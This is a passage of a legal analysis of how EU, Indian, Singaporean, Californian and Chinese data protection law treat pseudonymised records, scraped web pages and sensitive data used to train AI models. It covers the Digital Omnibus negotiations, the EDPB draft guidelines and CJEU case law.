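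### The attempt to change the GDPR's definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. One amendment would have added an entity-relative test to Article 4(1). Information would not be personal for a company that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could. This follows *EDPS v SRB* fairly closely. But the proposal added that information would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

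That addition is hard to reconcile with the Court's ruling on onward transfers. If a developer holds coded patient records that it cannot trace to anyone and sells them to an insurer that can, the sale is a transfer of personal data under the judgment. The developer could have argued under the Commission's wording that it had never handled personal data. The package would also have let the Commission set criteria, through secondary legislation, for when pseudonymized data stop being personal.

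The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both parts in a joint opinion. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also argued that the Commission should not decide what is no longer personal data, because that decision determines where the whole law applies. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the head of the EDPS said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

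The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland, complained that dropping the new definition would undermine some of the package's most important simplification. They have a reasonable case. A company that receives coded data now has to rely on a judgment with several conditions, and a rule in the GDPR itself would be easier to apply. Companies would also have more reason to remove identifiers if doing so clearly reduced their duties. But the judgment already gives a careful recipient much of this benefit, and the sentence about later recipients would have gone beyond clarifying the judgment.

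The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, rejected the change early. Their compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted both the revised definition and the Commission's power to set criteria, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. A revision in May instead provided for an EDPB opinion on pseudonymisation, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

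On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to both White and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) says the position contains "a relative definition of personal data". These accounts may differ only in emphasis. An earlier Council paper explains a new Article 29a that would move part of Recital 26, including the test of means reasonably likely to be used, into the body of the law. After *EDPS v SRB*, that test already produces different results for different holders of the same data, even with the definition in Article 4(1) unchanged.

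None of this is law, and negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. In late October, Rijo found no date for that vote. Members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that month that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, was due to lead the talks, but Lithuania, which takes over in January 2027, will probably lead them instead. Parliament could still revive the Commission's definition. Until the two institutions agree on a text, developers have to work with the existing article and the Court's interpretation of it.

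### A hospital sends coded records to an AI developer

Suppose a hospital replaces the names in 10,000 patient records with random codes and keeps the key. It sends the developer the codes with each patient's sex, year of birth, postcode area, diagnoses, medicines and dates of treatment. In one version, the developer trains a model for its own business. In the other, it trains a model for the hospital, on the hospital's instructions, and may not use the records for anything else. In each row of the table, the hospital is in the place listed, and that place's law applies to the developer.

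| Law | Developer acts for itself | Developer acts for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data unless the developer has no reasonably likely means of identifying patients | Personal data, on the EDPB's draft view |
| PDPA | Personal data if the developer can identify patients with information it has or is likely to get | Personal data for the hospital, and probably for the developer's duties |
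| DPDP Act | Unsettled | Personal data for the hospital, which carries the duties |
| California | Outside the state's privacy act if the file meets the federal de-identification standard | Same; if the file does not meet the standard, federal health privacy law applies |

Under the GDPR, the records are personal data for the hospital in both versions because it has the key. The hospital must have a legal ground to share them, meet the stricter conditions for health data, and tell patients about the recipient. The EDPB's draft contains almost the same example, in which a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the data are personal for the institute depends on the institute's own perspective.

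An AI developer is more likely than a research institute to be able to identify patients, because it may also hold a large part of the public web. Suppose the person in Lyon wrote in another post that they turned 50 this year and spent the first week of March in hospital. The developer could match those details and the insulin to one record, and then learn every other diagnosis in it. Saying that it had no interest in doing so would not help the developer much. To show that the file is anonymous in its hands, it would probably need coarser data, without exact treatment dates, and technical barriers between the file and its web collection. If it planned to pass the file on, it would also have to consider whether the next recipient could identify patients.

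When the developer works for the hospital, the EDPB's draft assesses identifiability from the hospital's perspective, so the GDPR still covers the file despite these precautions. The developer is then a processor and must have a contract with the hospital, follow its instructions, keep the records secure and report breaches to it.

Singapore's definition raises a similar question when the developer acts for itself. The developer's own web collection counts, but the hospital's key does not if the developer is unlikely to get access to it. An employee who deliberately matched an anonymised record to a public post without authorisation could also commit the re-identification offence. If the developer works for the hospital under a written contract, it becomes a "data intermediary", which must protect the records, delete them when they are no longer needed and notify the hospital of breaches.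 The hospital is responsible as if it had done the work itself. The definition refers to what "the organisation" can find out, which here could mean either the hospital or the developer. Reading it as the hospital makes more sense, since a developer without the key might otherwise have no duty to protect the file.

The result in India is the hardest to predict. The patients are clearly identifiable to the hospital, and on the objective reading that makes the file personal data for the developer too. The developer would then need consent or another ground in the Act, unless its training qualified for the exemption for research and statistics. On the relative reading, the developer may have no duties. A cautious company would assume the objective reading, because no provision of the Act states that a person stops being identifiable when someone else receives the file. The uncertainty matters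 less to a developer that works for the hospital, because the Act makes the hospital responsible for what its processors do and places almost no duties directly on them.

In California, the main privacy act largely leaves patient records to HIPAA, the federal law on health information. HIPAA allows a hospital to keep a key and still treat the records as de-identified, as long as it does not derive the codes from patient information or disclose how to reverse them. The hospital must also either remove 18 kinds of identifier or have an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. The file in this example would fail the first option because it contains exact treatment dates, and its postcode areas might also be too small. If the hospital reduced the dates to years and used large enough areas, the file could qualify in both versions of the example. California would then require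 any contract selling or licensing the file to prohibit re-identification. The edited file would still be personal data for a hospital in Lyon as long as that hospital kept the key.

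## Whether published information is protected

Much web text about people names them, as the three insulin posts do, so it is personal data under every definition. The laws differ mainly in how publication affects its protection. In the EU, people keep the GDPR's protection after they publish something about themselves. In India, they can lose the Act's protection altogether. In Singapore, a company no longer needs their consent, but most of its other duties remain.

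For a developer that scrapes the web, whether the law protects published information matters at least as much as how it defines personal data. Crawlers mostly collect pages that anyone can open, so an exemption for public data could cover a large part of a training set. The argument over coded records mainly affects files that developers get privately, for example from hospitals or banks.

### Scraping under the GDPR

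The GDPR has no general exemption for published data. The EU's Court of Justice rejected such an exemption in 2008, under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Two Finnish companies had printed public tax records on about 1.2 million people in a newspaper and offered them by text message. The Court held that the directive still covered the records, because otherwise a state could remove protection from information just by publishing it.

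A developer therefore needs a legal ground before it scrapes a page that names someone. Consent is rarely practical, because the developer has no contact with the people concerned and often can't tell who they are. Posting something publicly is not consent either, as Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) notes in its summary of the EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026. Private developers usually rely on legitimate interest instead. Under the EDPB draft, they must meet three conditions to do so.

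The developer must pursue a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's. Developers can usually meet this requirement. The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a commercial interest can qualify, and the Board's examples include developing a chatbot and improving threat detection, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

Using personal data must also be necessary for that interest. The Board wants developers to consider synthetic data before they collect anything, and to collect only what they need. It is hard to predict how strictly an authority would apply this to a general chatbot. A developer could do without the post from Lyon, but if it removed every such post, its training data would no longer have the breadth of the web.

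Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's. SKW Schwarz reports that the Board gives particular weight to people's control over their own data, to the risk that feeling watched discourages them from speaking, and to what they could reasonably expect. Those expectations are changing because, after years of news about generative AI, people may now know that others can use what they post, according to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*. The Board still expects the answer to vary with the type of website.

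Technical signals also affect whether published information is protected. Many site owners publish a robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should not fetch, or an ai.txt file with similar instructions about AI. Others require a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. According to a comment published by Pinsent Masons, if a platform uses these measures and makes clear that it opposes AI training, a scraper cannot justify scraping it merely because the content is public. France's regulator uses similar factors. Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* lists whether the data are publicly accessible, what kind of site they come from, and whether the site restricts scraping in its terms or by technical means.

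In one of the Board's examples, a person uploads data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and gives users some warning about what may happen to their content. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, takes this to mean in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that scraping for AI is allowed on such a platform. That reading is slightly too permissive. The warning and the lack of a prohibition help a developer with the balancing test but do not remove its other duties.

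A developer can improve its position with safeguards. The Board recommends that, before collection, it define precise criteria, filter out certain categories of data, and avoid sites that by their nature contain sensitive material or clearly oppose scraping. Afterwards, it can search for recognisable patterns such as phone numbers, replace real details with synthetic ones, and delete or pseudonymize personal data as early as possible. Measures that reduce memorization during training also count in its favour. Many developers already do some of this, but Slaughter and May expect difficulty with the Board's suggestion to exclude sites about vulnerable groups and content that appears to be for logged-in users only.

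The developer must also tell people about its scraping. It may not have to contact each person if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must still publish a notice, according to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*. The Board also considers it good practice to let people opt out before collection begins, as Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) reports. Neither measure does much for someone who has never heard of the developer. The person in Lyon would have to guess which companies might scrape the post and then visit each one's website.

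In the draft, the Board acknowledges that a controller may not know what it has collected, and that nobody can yet easily make a model unlearn something. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the Board for not always adjusting its requirements to reflect these limits. The criticism is fair for untargeted crawling. A developer that collects only pages in one language from a few hundred chosen sites can inspect its sources, but one that collects billions of pages can only sample them.

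There is some evidence that legitimate interest can succeed in court. In May 2025, the higher regional court in Cologne accepted it as a ground when refusing to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. But the court was ruling on an urgent application, and Meta could notify its own users and offer them a way to object. A company that scrapes other people's sites has a weaker case on both notice and objection. The EDPB's draft is also not final. The consultation on it closed on 30 October 2026, and Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

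### The proposed EU article on AI training

The Digital Omnibus would also add an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would let controllers rely on legitimate interest, "where appropriate", when they need personal data to develop or operate an AI system. Controllers could not rely on it where another law requires consent, or where the interests of the person whose data is used outweigh their own, especially if that person is a child.

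According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission would require controllers, as a condition, to show that they minimise data, are transparent and offer an unconditional right to object. Under the existing Article 21, people who object to a use based on legitimate interest must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling reasons to continue. An unconditional right would let the person in Lyon object without explaining why.

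The member states changed their minds about the article more than once. In a draft of 15 April 2026 they rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later the idea was back, as Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*, reported. A recital in that May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), repeats much of the Commission's wording, including the balancing test and data minimisation, but leaves out the unconditional right to object. (It also calls for measures to protect "against non-disclosure" of data left in a model, which presumably should read "disclosure".)

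A draft by the Irish presidency, now numbered Article 88bis, leaked in September. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, Europe's federation of education unions, complained that the draft had dropped the Commission's protections for children and on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. It accepted that the GDPR's general balancing test still mentions children, but thought this too weak for schools.

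The member states approved their version on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it confirms that controllers may rely on legitimate interest to use personal data for developing and operating AI. The version also states that safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to any use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal ground. People would therefore keep their existing right to object but not gain the stronger one the Commission proposed.

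The article's effect would depend on whether it leaves the balancing test intact. The campaign group noyb thinks it does not. Its response to the vote, *AI* (2026), argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they train or use AI. It points out that the article would cover old chats and social media posts as well as scraped pages, including data about people who never used an AI company's products. KIberblick, by contrast, argues that the test remains because it is part of the provision the new article refers to.

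KIberblick's reading is better, because processing permitted under Article 6(1)(f) must normally meet that provision's conditions, and "automatically lawful" goes further than the reported text. But noyb is right that the references to Article 21 and to the controller's general duties add nothing, since both already apply. Its slogan also obscures the education unions' subtler point that, even if the test survives, a court might give a developer's interest more weight once the legislature has singled it out for approval.

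Supporters mainly want certainty. EAIF (2026), an industry group, welcomed the Commission's article as a clarification that AI development can rely on legitimate interest. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting the article together with an exception for sensitive data included in training sets incidentally. Without such a rule, one national authority might accept a model that another orders the developer to withdraw. But most of this risk would remain if the balancing test were kept, since authorities could still weigh the same facts differently.

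The EDPB and the EDPS saw no need for the article, according to a summary of their joint opinion in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. White cites a business lawyer, Lokke Moerel of Morrison & Foerster, who argued that the Commission's proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solved. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The survey covers one small group, but its members work for companies that would benefit from looser rules.

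Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The AI article does not seem to be the reason, at least for Germany, because noyb counts Germany among the article's supporters. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany objected to the rules on cookies and wanted an impact assessment first. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

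### India's exemption for self-published data

India's rule depends on who published the information. Under section 3(c)(ii), which takes effect in May 2027, the DPDP Act does not apply to personal data that the data subject has "made or caused to be made publicly available". The Act's example is a woman who reveals personal data on social media while blogging about her views. The Act also does not apply if someone else published the data because a law in force in India required it.

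The exemption has a much greater effect than legitimate interest does under the GDPR. Under the Act, a developer that trains on exempt data needs no legal ground and has no duty to the person to secure, correct or erase it. The person in Pune who posts about taking insulin loses all of these protections for that post.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers the stranger's copy, which no law required the stranger to put online. The exemption may attach to the information, so that a fact is unprotected everywhere once the person has published it. This reading has some support, because it seems odd to protect a sentence on one site when the same sentence is available on another. But the Act defines "data" as a "representation" of information, which suggests that each copy counts separately. Treating copies separately also protects people who change their minds. If the person in Pune deletes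 the original, companies could not keep relying on copies that the person never chose to make.

No court has decided whether the copy is protected, so a cautious developer would treat it as if it were. Indian law is looser than the GDPR for the original post, but it would then be stricter for the copy, because the developer could not rely on legitimate interest. The developer would have to ask the person for consent or leave the page out, unless it qualified for the separate exemption for research and statistics.

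Other people write much of the information on the web about any given person. A newspaper interview probably qualifies for the exemption if the person agreed to it, since they "caused" its publication. A neighbour's complaint or a customer's review that names a shop assistant probably does not. A court judgment may qualify if Indian law requires its publication, but an entry in a French company register does not, because the obligation must come from Indian law. The exemption can also cover only part of a page. If someone writes "my husband and I both take insulin", it covers the information about the writer's health but not the husband's.

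The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, calls this test unworkable for AI training. A crawler can record where it found a sentence, but not whether the person described wrote it, agreed to it or knows about it. Usernames don't settle this, because people use pseudonyms and impersonate others. IAMAI wants the government to exempt training on publicly available data. Once section 17(5) is in force, the government could do this without amending the Act, because the section lets it exempt classes of controllers from any provision during the Act's first five years.

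IAMAI is right about large, untargeted crawls, but that does not mean the law should ignore who published something. If any public page qualified, a former partner who posted someone's diagnosis out of spite would also remove that person's protection against AI developers. A company that chooses its sources can also apply the test more easily. For example, it could accept personal blogs and official registers and reject gossip forums.

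### Singapore's exception and the 2026 guidelines

The First Schedule of Singapore's PDPA lets organisations collect, use and disclose personal data without consent if the data are "publicly available", whoever published them. The Act defines this term as generally available to the public. A developer relying on this exception must still meet the Act's other requirements, such as keeping the data secure and handling people's requests about them.

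Section 18 also limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026) from DSCI, an Indian industry body for data protection, notes that the regulator's June draft on generative AI made the exception subject to this test. Training a general chatbot would probably pass, but collecting the same pages to build a tool for finding out who has diabetes probably would not.

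The Personal Data Protection Commission published its final guidelines on generative AI on 20 July 2026, according to CADE's *Singapore issues guidance on using personal data in generative AI systems* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) reports that the preceding consultation, which ran from 2 June to 1 July, drew generally positive responses. The guidelines are advisory, so they show how the Commission reads the Act but do not bind a court.

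Developers can rely on the exception to scrape pages for training if anyone can open them without restriction, according to Rahmat Lim's *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI*. Most of the new guidance concerns what the regulator calls digital barriers. The June draft defined these as technical or financial measures that meaningfully restrict access, such as paywalls, registration, authentication and tools that block automated access, according to DSCI and Digital Watch's *Singapore consults on personal data rules for generative AI*.

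Data behind a barrier can still be publicly available, as BritCham Singapore's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) explains. The developer has to assess the barrier, and Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* lists four factors: the barrier's purpose, its effect, the number and complexity of the steps to get past it, and whether the same data are available elsewhere online without restriction. If a news site asks for an email address before showing an article, the article may still count as public because anyone can supply an address in seconds. Posts in a support group that checks whether applicants have diabetes before admitting them are less likely to count as public, because the check exists to keep outsiders from reading them.

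Under the last factor, a stranger's copy has the opposite effect from the one it probably has in India. If the person in Singapore posts only in a members' forum and someone copies the post to an open site, the copy makes it easier to argue that the information is publicly available, even though the person may have done nothing to make it public. The reasonableness test might still protect them, but the guidelines' factors alone would favour the developer.

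Websites use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. The EDPB's draft still treats the file as evidence of what people expect. In Singapore, it is arguably not a barrier, because it does not restrict access.

A developer generally needs consent to train on data that are not publicly available, such as customers' private conversations with a chatbot. According to Stephenson Harwood, the regulator considers a general notice insufficient if it does not specifically identify AI training as the intended use. A statement that the company uses data "to improve our services" would presumably be insufficient. In its June consultation, the regulator described an AI-specific notice as an explicit statement that the purposes include AI model development, and asked whether organisations should also provide one in other situations, according to Rahmat Lim's *PDPC consults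 on proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data*.

Since 2021 the PDPA has had its own legitimate interests exception to consent, which requires the organisation to assess likely harm to people and disclose that it is relying on the exception. A developer could try to use this exception for data behind a paywall, but it would have to show that the benefits outweigh any adverse effect on the people concerned.

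### California and China

California excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information, so most of the state's privacy act does not apply to it. The exclusion covers government records and information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" was lawfully made public by the consumer or by widely distributed media. It also covers information from anyone the consumer disclosed it to without restricting the audience, so a stranger's copy of a post that anyone could read probably qualifies. India could use a similar test to answer part of IAMAI's complaint without exempting everything online. If the test depended on a developer's reasonable belief about who published a page, a reasonable mistake would not make training on that page unlawful.

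China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers published data, but Articles 13 and 27 let companies use it without consent within a "reasonable scope" if people disclosed it themselves or someone else disclosed it lawfully. People can refuse this use, and a company needs consent if the use would have a major impact on someone's rights and interests. These rules give people a clearer right to refuse than the GDPR's Article 21 does, even though China's law is more permissive by default.

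### The six pages under each law

The table shows how each country's law applies to the two pages about its resident, assuming that the law covers the developer, the Indian Act is fully in force, and anyone can open all six pages.

| Person and law | Original post | Stranger's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, GDPR | Developer must pass the balancing test | Same, but the test is harder to pass |
| Pune, DPDP Act | Outside the Act | Probably needs consent |
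| Singapore, PDPA | No consent needed if the purpose is reasonable | Same |

The Lyon pages also need an exception from the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, because they reveal someone's health. The copy is harder to justify under the balancing test because the person in Lyon did not choose the second site and may not know it exists. Someone who posts on a large open platform might expect search engines and perhaps AI companies to collect the post, but it is difficult to assume the same when somebody else created the page.

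A developer would therefore do best to keep the originals and discard the copies, which is safe for all three people, but ordinary deduplication software does not apply this rule. If the software keeps the stranger's copy of the Pune post instead of the original, the developer loses a page it could freely use and is left with one that probably needs consent. The trained model may be practically identical either way, and an auditor who later gets it to repeat the sentence could not tell from the output which page was in the training data.

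### What a training pipeline must record

To show that it obeyed each law, a developer needs information about the page's publication that isn't in the text itself. The laws rarely require these records explicitly, but the developer needs them to establish the facts on which each rule depends. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

| Record | GDPR | DPDP Act | PDPA |
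|---|---|---|---|
| Web address and time of collection | Accuracy and source of the data | Whether the page was public | Whether the page was public |
| Who published the page, and whether it describes them | Affects the balancing test | Decides the exemption | Not needed |
| Any law that required publication | May affect expectations | Decides the exemption | Not needed |
| Login, paywall or CAPTCHA | Affects expectations | Helps show whether the page was public | Decides whether the exception is available |
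| robots.txt, ai.txt and site terms | Affects expectations | Not needed | Of limited use |
| Objections and opt-outs | Needed | Needed if training relies on consent | Needed if training relies on consent |
| Notice shown to the company's own users | Needed | Needed if training relies on consent | Must mention AI training |

The time of collection matters because pages change. Singapore's regulator has long accepted that an organisation may keep using data that were publicly available when it collected them, even if the person later makes them private. A developer can benefit from this only if it can prove when it collected the data. In the EU, Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* lists timestamps among the Board's measures for accuracy. A robots.txt file can also change, so the developer needs the version in place when its crawler visited.

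Some of this information is easy to keep because standard web-archive files already store each page's address, the time of the visit and the server's response. Developers often lose the connection between the text and these records when software extracts the text, removes duplicates and mixes the rest into one large file. They can prevent this by giving each page an identifier and keeping it through every stage. When they remove duplicates, they should also keep the addresses of the discarded pages, since one may be the original that the person published.

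A web-archive file does not record whether the person a page describes also wrote it. India's exemption depends entirely on this, so the developer would have to infer it from account names, profile pages and the wording of the text. Doing so across the web would produce a large index of who wrote what about whom, which is itself personal data and conflicts with the GDPR's data minimisation principle. The developer could limit the index to Indian pages only if it could reliably identify them.

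## Sensitive data: which categories exist and what follows from them

The two Lyon pages reveal someone's health, and the GDPR bans the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so a developer that passes the balancing test for these pages still needs an exception before it can use them. India's DPDP Act and Singapore's PDPA contain no such ban, so the same sentence about insulin falls under their ordinary rules.

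### Which data each law singles out

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Criminal convictions have a separate rule in Article 10. Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data, but most of them, such as medical care or explicit consent, do not fit a company that trains a general chatbot on strangers' web pages.

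India's Parliament chose not to have such a list. The withdrawn 2019 bill gave extra protection to data on health, finances, caste and religious belief, among others, but the 2023 Act protects a diagnosis and a delivery address in the same way. The government still considers sensitivity when it designates significant data fiduciaries, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act does not specify which data count as sensitive for that purpose. The Data Protection Board must also consider the type of data when it sets a penalty.

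An older Indian list of sensitive data remains in force until May 2027. Rules made in 2011 under the Information Technology Act cover passwords, payment details, health, medical records, sexual orientation and biometrics, and companies need written consent to collect these. The rules depend on section 43A of that Act, which section 44(2) of the DPDP Act will then remove. They hardly affect web scraping, because they exclude information that is freely available in the public domain and, as the government said in 2011, apply only to companies located in India. They matter more to an Indian hospital that shares its records with an AI developer.

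Singapore's PDPA has no list of sensitive categories either, but its regulator expects organisations to protect medical and financial details more carefully than a work email address. Under regulations from 2021, organisations must also report leaks of certain types of data because such leaks are presumed to cause significant harm. These types include income, card numbers and treatment for HIV, schizophrenia or addiction, but not treatment for diabetes or data that were already public.

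China and California have longer lists than the GDPR in some respects and shorter ones in others.

| Kind of data | GDPR | India, 2011 rules | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | No | Not named | Yes |
| Political opinions | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| Religious beliefs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
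| Financial accounts | No | Yes | Yes | Only with a code or password that gives access |
| Location | No | No | Tracking of movements | If precise to within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) |

China's list of sensitive data is only a set of examples. Article 28 of its Personal Information Protection Law covers any data whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property, so political opinions may qualify although the article does not name them. It also covers all data about children under 14. A company must assess the impact of using sensitive data before it does so, whatever its legal ground. If that ground is consent, the company must obtain it separately from any other consent.

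Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive data, but only if the business uses the data to infer characteristics about them. Information that meets the state's definition of publicly available does not count as sensitive. California's list of sensitive categories would therefore seldom affect a developer that trains a model on open web pages to teach it language.

### When ordinary details reveal sensitive ones

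A page can reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. *OT* (C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests. The ethics authority published such declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name is a use of sensitive data because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

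The Court went further in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21) in July 2023. Facebook collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, which might include a dating site or a political party's page, and linked these visits to their accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data can reveal a sensitive category, even if the user only opened the page. It also said that it makes no difference whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it (Korff, 2024). Under California's rule, by contrast, the company's purpose can be decisive.

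*Meta Platforms* also covers datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data. If a company cannot separate the two when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Read literally, this could make an entire web crawl unlawful because of a single post about insulin.

The Court has not said how strong an inference must be. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. On this reasoning, the sentence "off to collect insulin from the pharmacy" is health data about the writer, even though the insulin may be for a parent. But if every possible inference counted, a surname that hints at ethnic origin would also be sensitive, and Article 9 would cover almost every page about a person. A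 leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited the article to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing its proposal, so the case law still applies.

### What filters can remove

Even without weak inferences, a web-sized training set almost certainly contains sensitive data. Suppose only one in a million pages reveals such a fact about an identifiable person, and that pages are independent of each other. The chance that a billion pages include none is

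(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁹) ≈ e^(−1000),

which is zero for any practical purpose. The real share is surely much higher, since people discuss their illnesses, faith and politics online all the time. The EDPB's draft on scraping gives social media posts about health or political opinions as an example of what a developer may collect unintentionally, according to IAPP.

A keyword filter is the simplest way to remove pages that reveal someone's health. A filter that deletes every page containing "insulin" would also remove pharmacology lectures and news about drug prices, which don't reveal anyone's health. It would miss "my pump went off in the meeting again", from which many readers would infer that the writer probably has diabetes.

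Keyword filters can be imprecise. When Google built C4, a large English web corpus for training language models, it removed every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual and obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only about 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. Google's list was not meant to find sensitive personal data, but a list of diseases or religions used for that purpose would also ignore the context in which a word appears.

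A classifier, a program trained to judge a page from its wording, can do better. It can learn to tell "I inject before breakfast" from "patients inject before breakfast". Developers rarely publish error rates for this task on ordinary web text, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose that of a billion pages about identifiable people, 2%, or 20 million, reveal something sensitive.

| Classifier setting | Sensitive pages missed | Harmless pages discarded |
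|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 200,000 | 9.8 million |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 10% | 20,000 | 98 million |

The stricter setting discards a tenth of the harmless pages and still leaves 20,000 sensitive ones. To remove them all, the classifier would have to make no mistakes in 20 million. Its mistakes would also affect some groups more than others, because a system that flags mentions of illness or religion removes much of what patients and believers write about their own lives. The finished model would then contain less information about them.

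A filter can greatly reduce the amount of sensitive data, which lowers the risk that a model will reveal it, but it cannot satisfy a rule that allows none. In IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*, Le Grand similarly said of safeguards that certainty is "quite difficult" to reach. General-purpose training in Europe therefore needs either an exception for the sensitive data that remains or a narrower reading of the ban.

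### Data that people manifestly made public

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban for data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". The original Lyon post probably qualifies, because the writer stated the fact openly under their own name.

Courts and regulators read the exception narrowly. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that people do not manifestly publish their interests by visiting a website. Clicking "like" or "share" counts only if they have chosen, through settings and with full knowledge, to make those clicks visible to an unlimited number of people. The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT wrote in 2024 that public accessibility alone is not enough and that the person must have intended to publish the data by a clear affirmative action. It is therefore doubtful that a post qualifies if it is public only because of the platform's default setting.

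The exception also covers only what people publish about themselves, so developers have the same difficulty checking who published the data as they do under India's exemption for self-published data.

### The search-engine comparison

The other argument starts from *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case in which four people had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. The linked pages included a satirical montage about a politician's private life, an article naming a former public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, and reports of a man's conviction for sexual assaults on children. If Article 9 had applied to Google exactly as it does to a publisher, Google would have needed an exception for every sensitive page before indexing it, and no general search engine could have operated.

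The Court held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google has to examine a link when the person concerned asks for its removal. It must then normally remove the link, unless an exception applies or keeping it is strictly necessary to protect people's freedom of information.

The EDPB draft says this reasoning "can be relevant" to scraping for AI. According to Pinsent Masons, the developer's activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways, and any sensitive data must be incidental and residual, with no intention to collect them. It must also be difficult or impossible for the developer to assess what sensitive data it is processing. The draft also requires technical and organisational measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data. A developer that deliberately crawls a diabetes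 forum to improve its model's medical answers would fail, however good its filters were, because it intended to collect sensitive data.

Lawyers disagree about whether the draft requires an Article 9(2) exception whenever a developer can't prevent the collection of sensitive data. Sidley thinks it does, and treats the search-engine reasoning as an added nuance. Alston & Bird also reads the ban as covering accidental collection, though a controller may be able to justify it. Slaughter and May thinks residual collection is not necessarily unlawful without an exception. The draft's summary supports both sides, since it first says that the developer needs an exception and then turns to the Court's reasoning about search engines. Slaughter and May's reading makes more sense of the draft as a whole, because a developer that already had an exception would not need the comparison with search engines.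 The Board should state that reading plainly in the final version.

The comparison between search engines and AI developers is less certain to hold. Both process more pages than anyone could check in advance. But Privacy World objects that a search engine can remove one person from its results, while the developer of a trained model has no equivalent way to remove one person from the model. An output filter only partly fills this gap because, as a version of the same article in the National Law Review points out, it leaves the data in the weights. The Court could accept a ban that takes effect on request because Google was able to comply.

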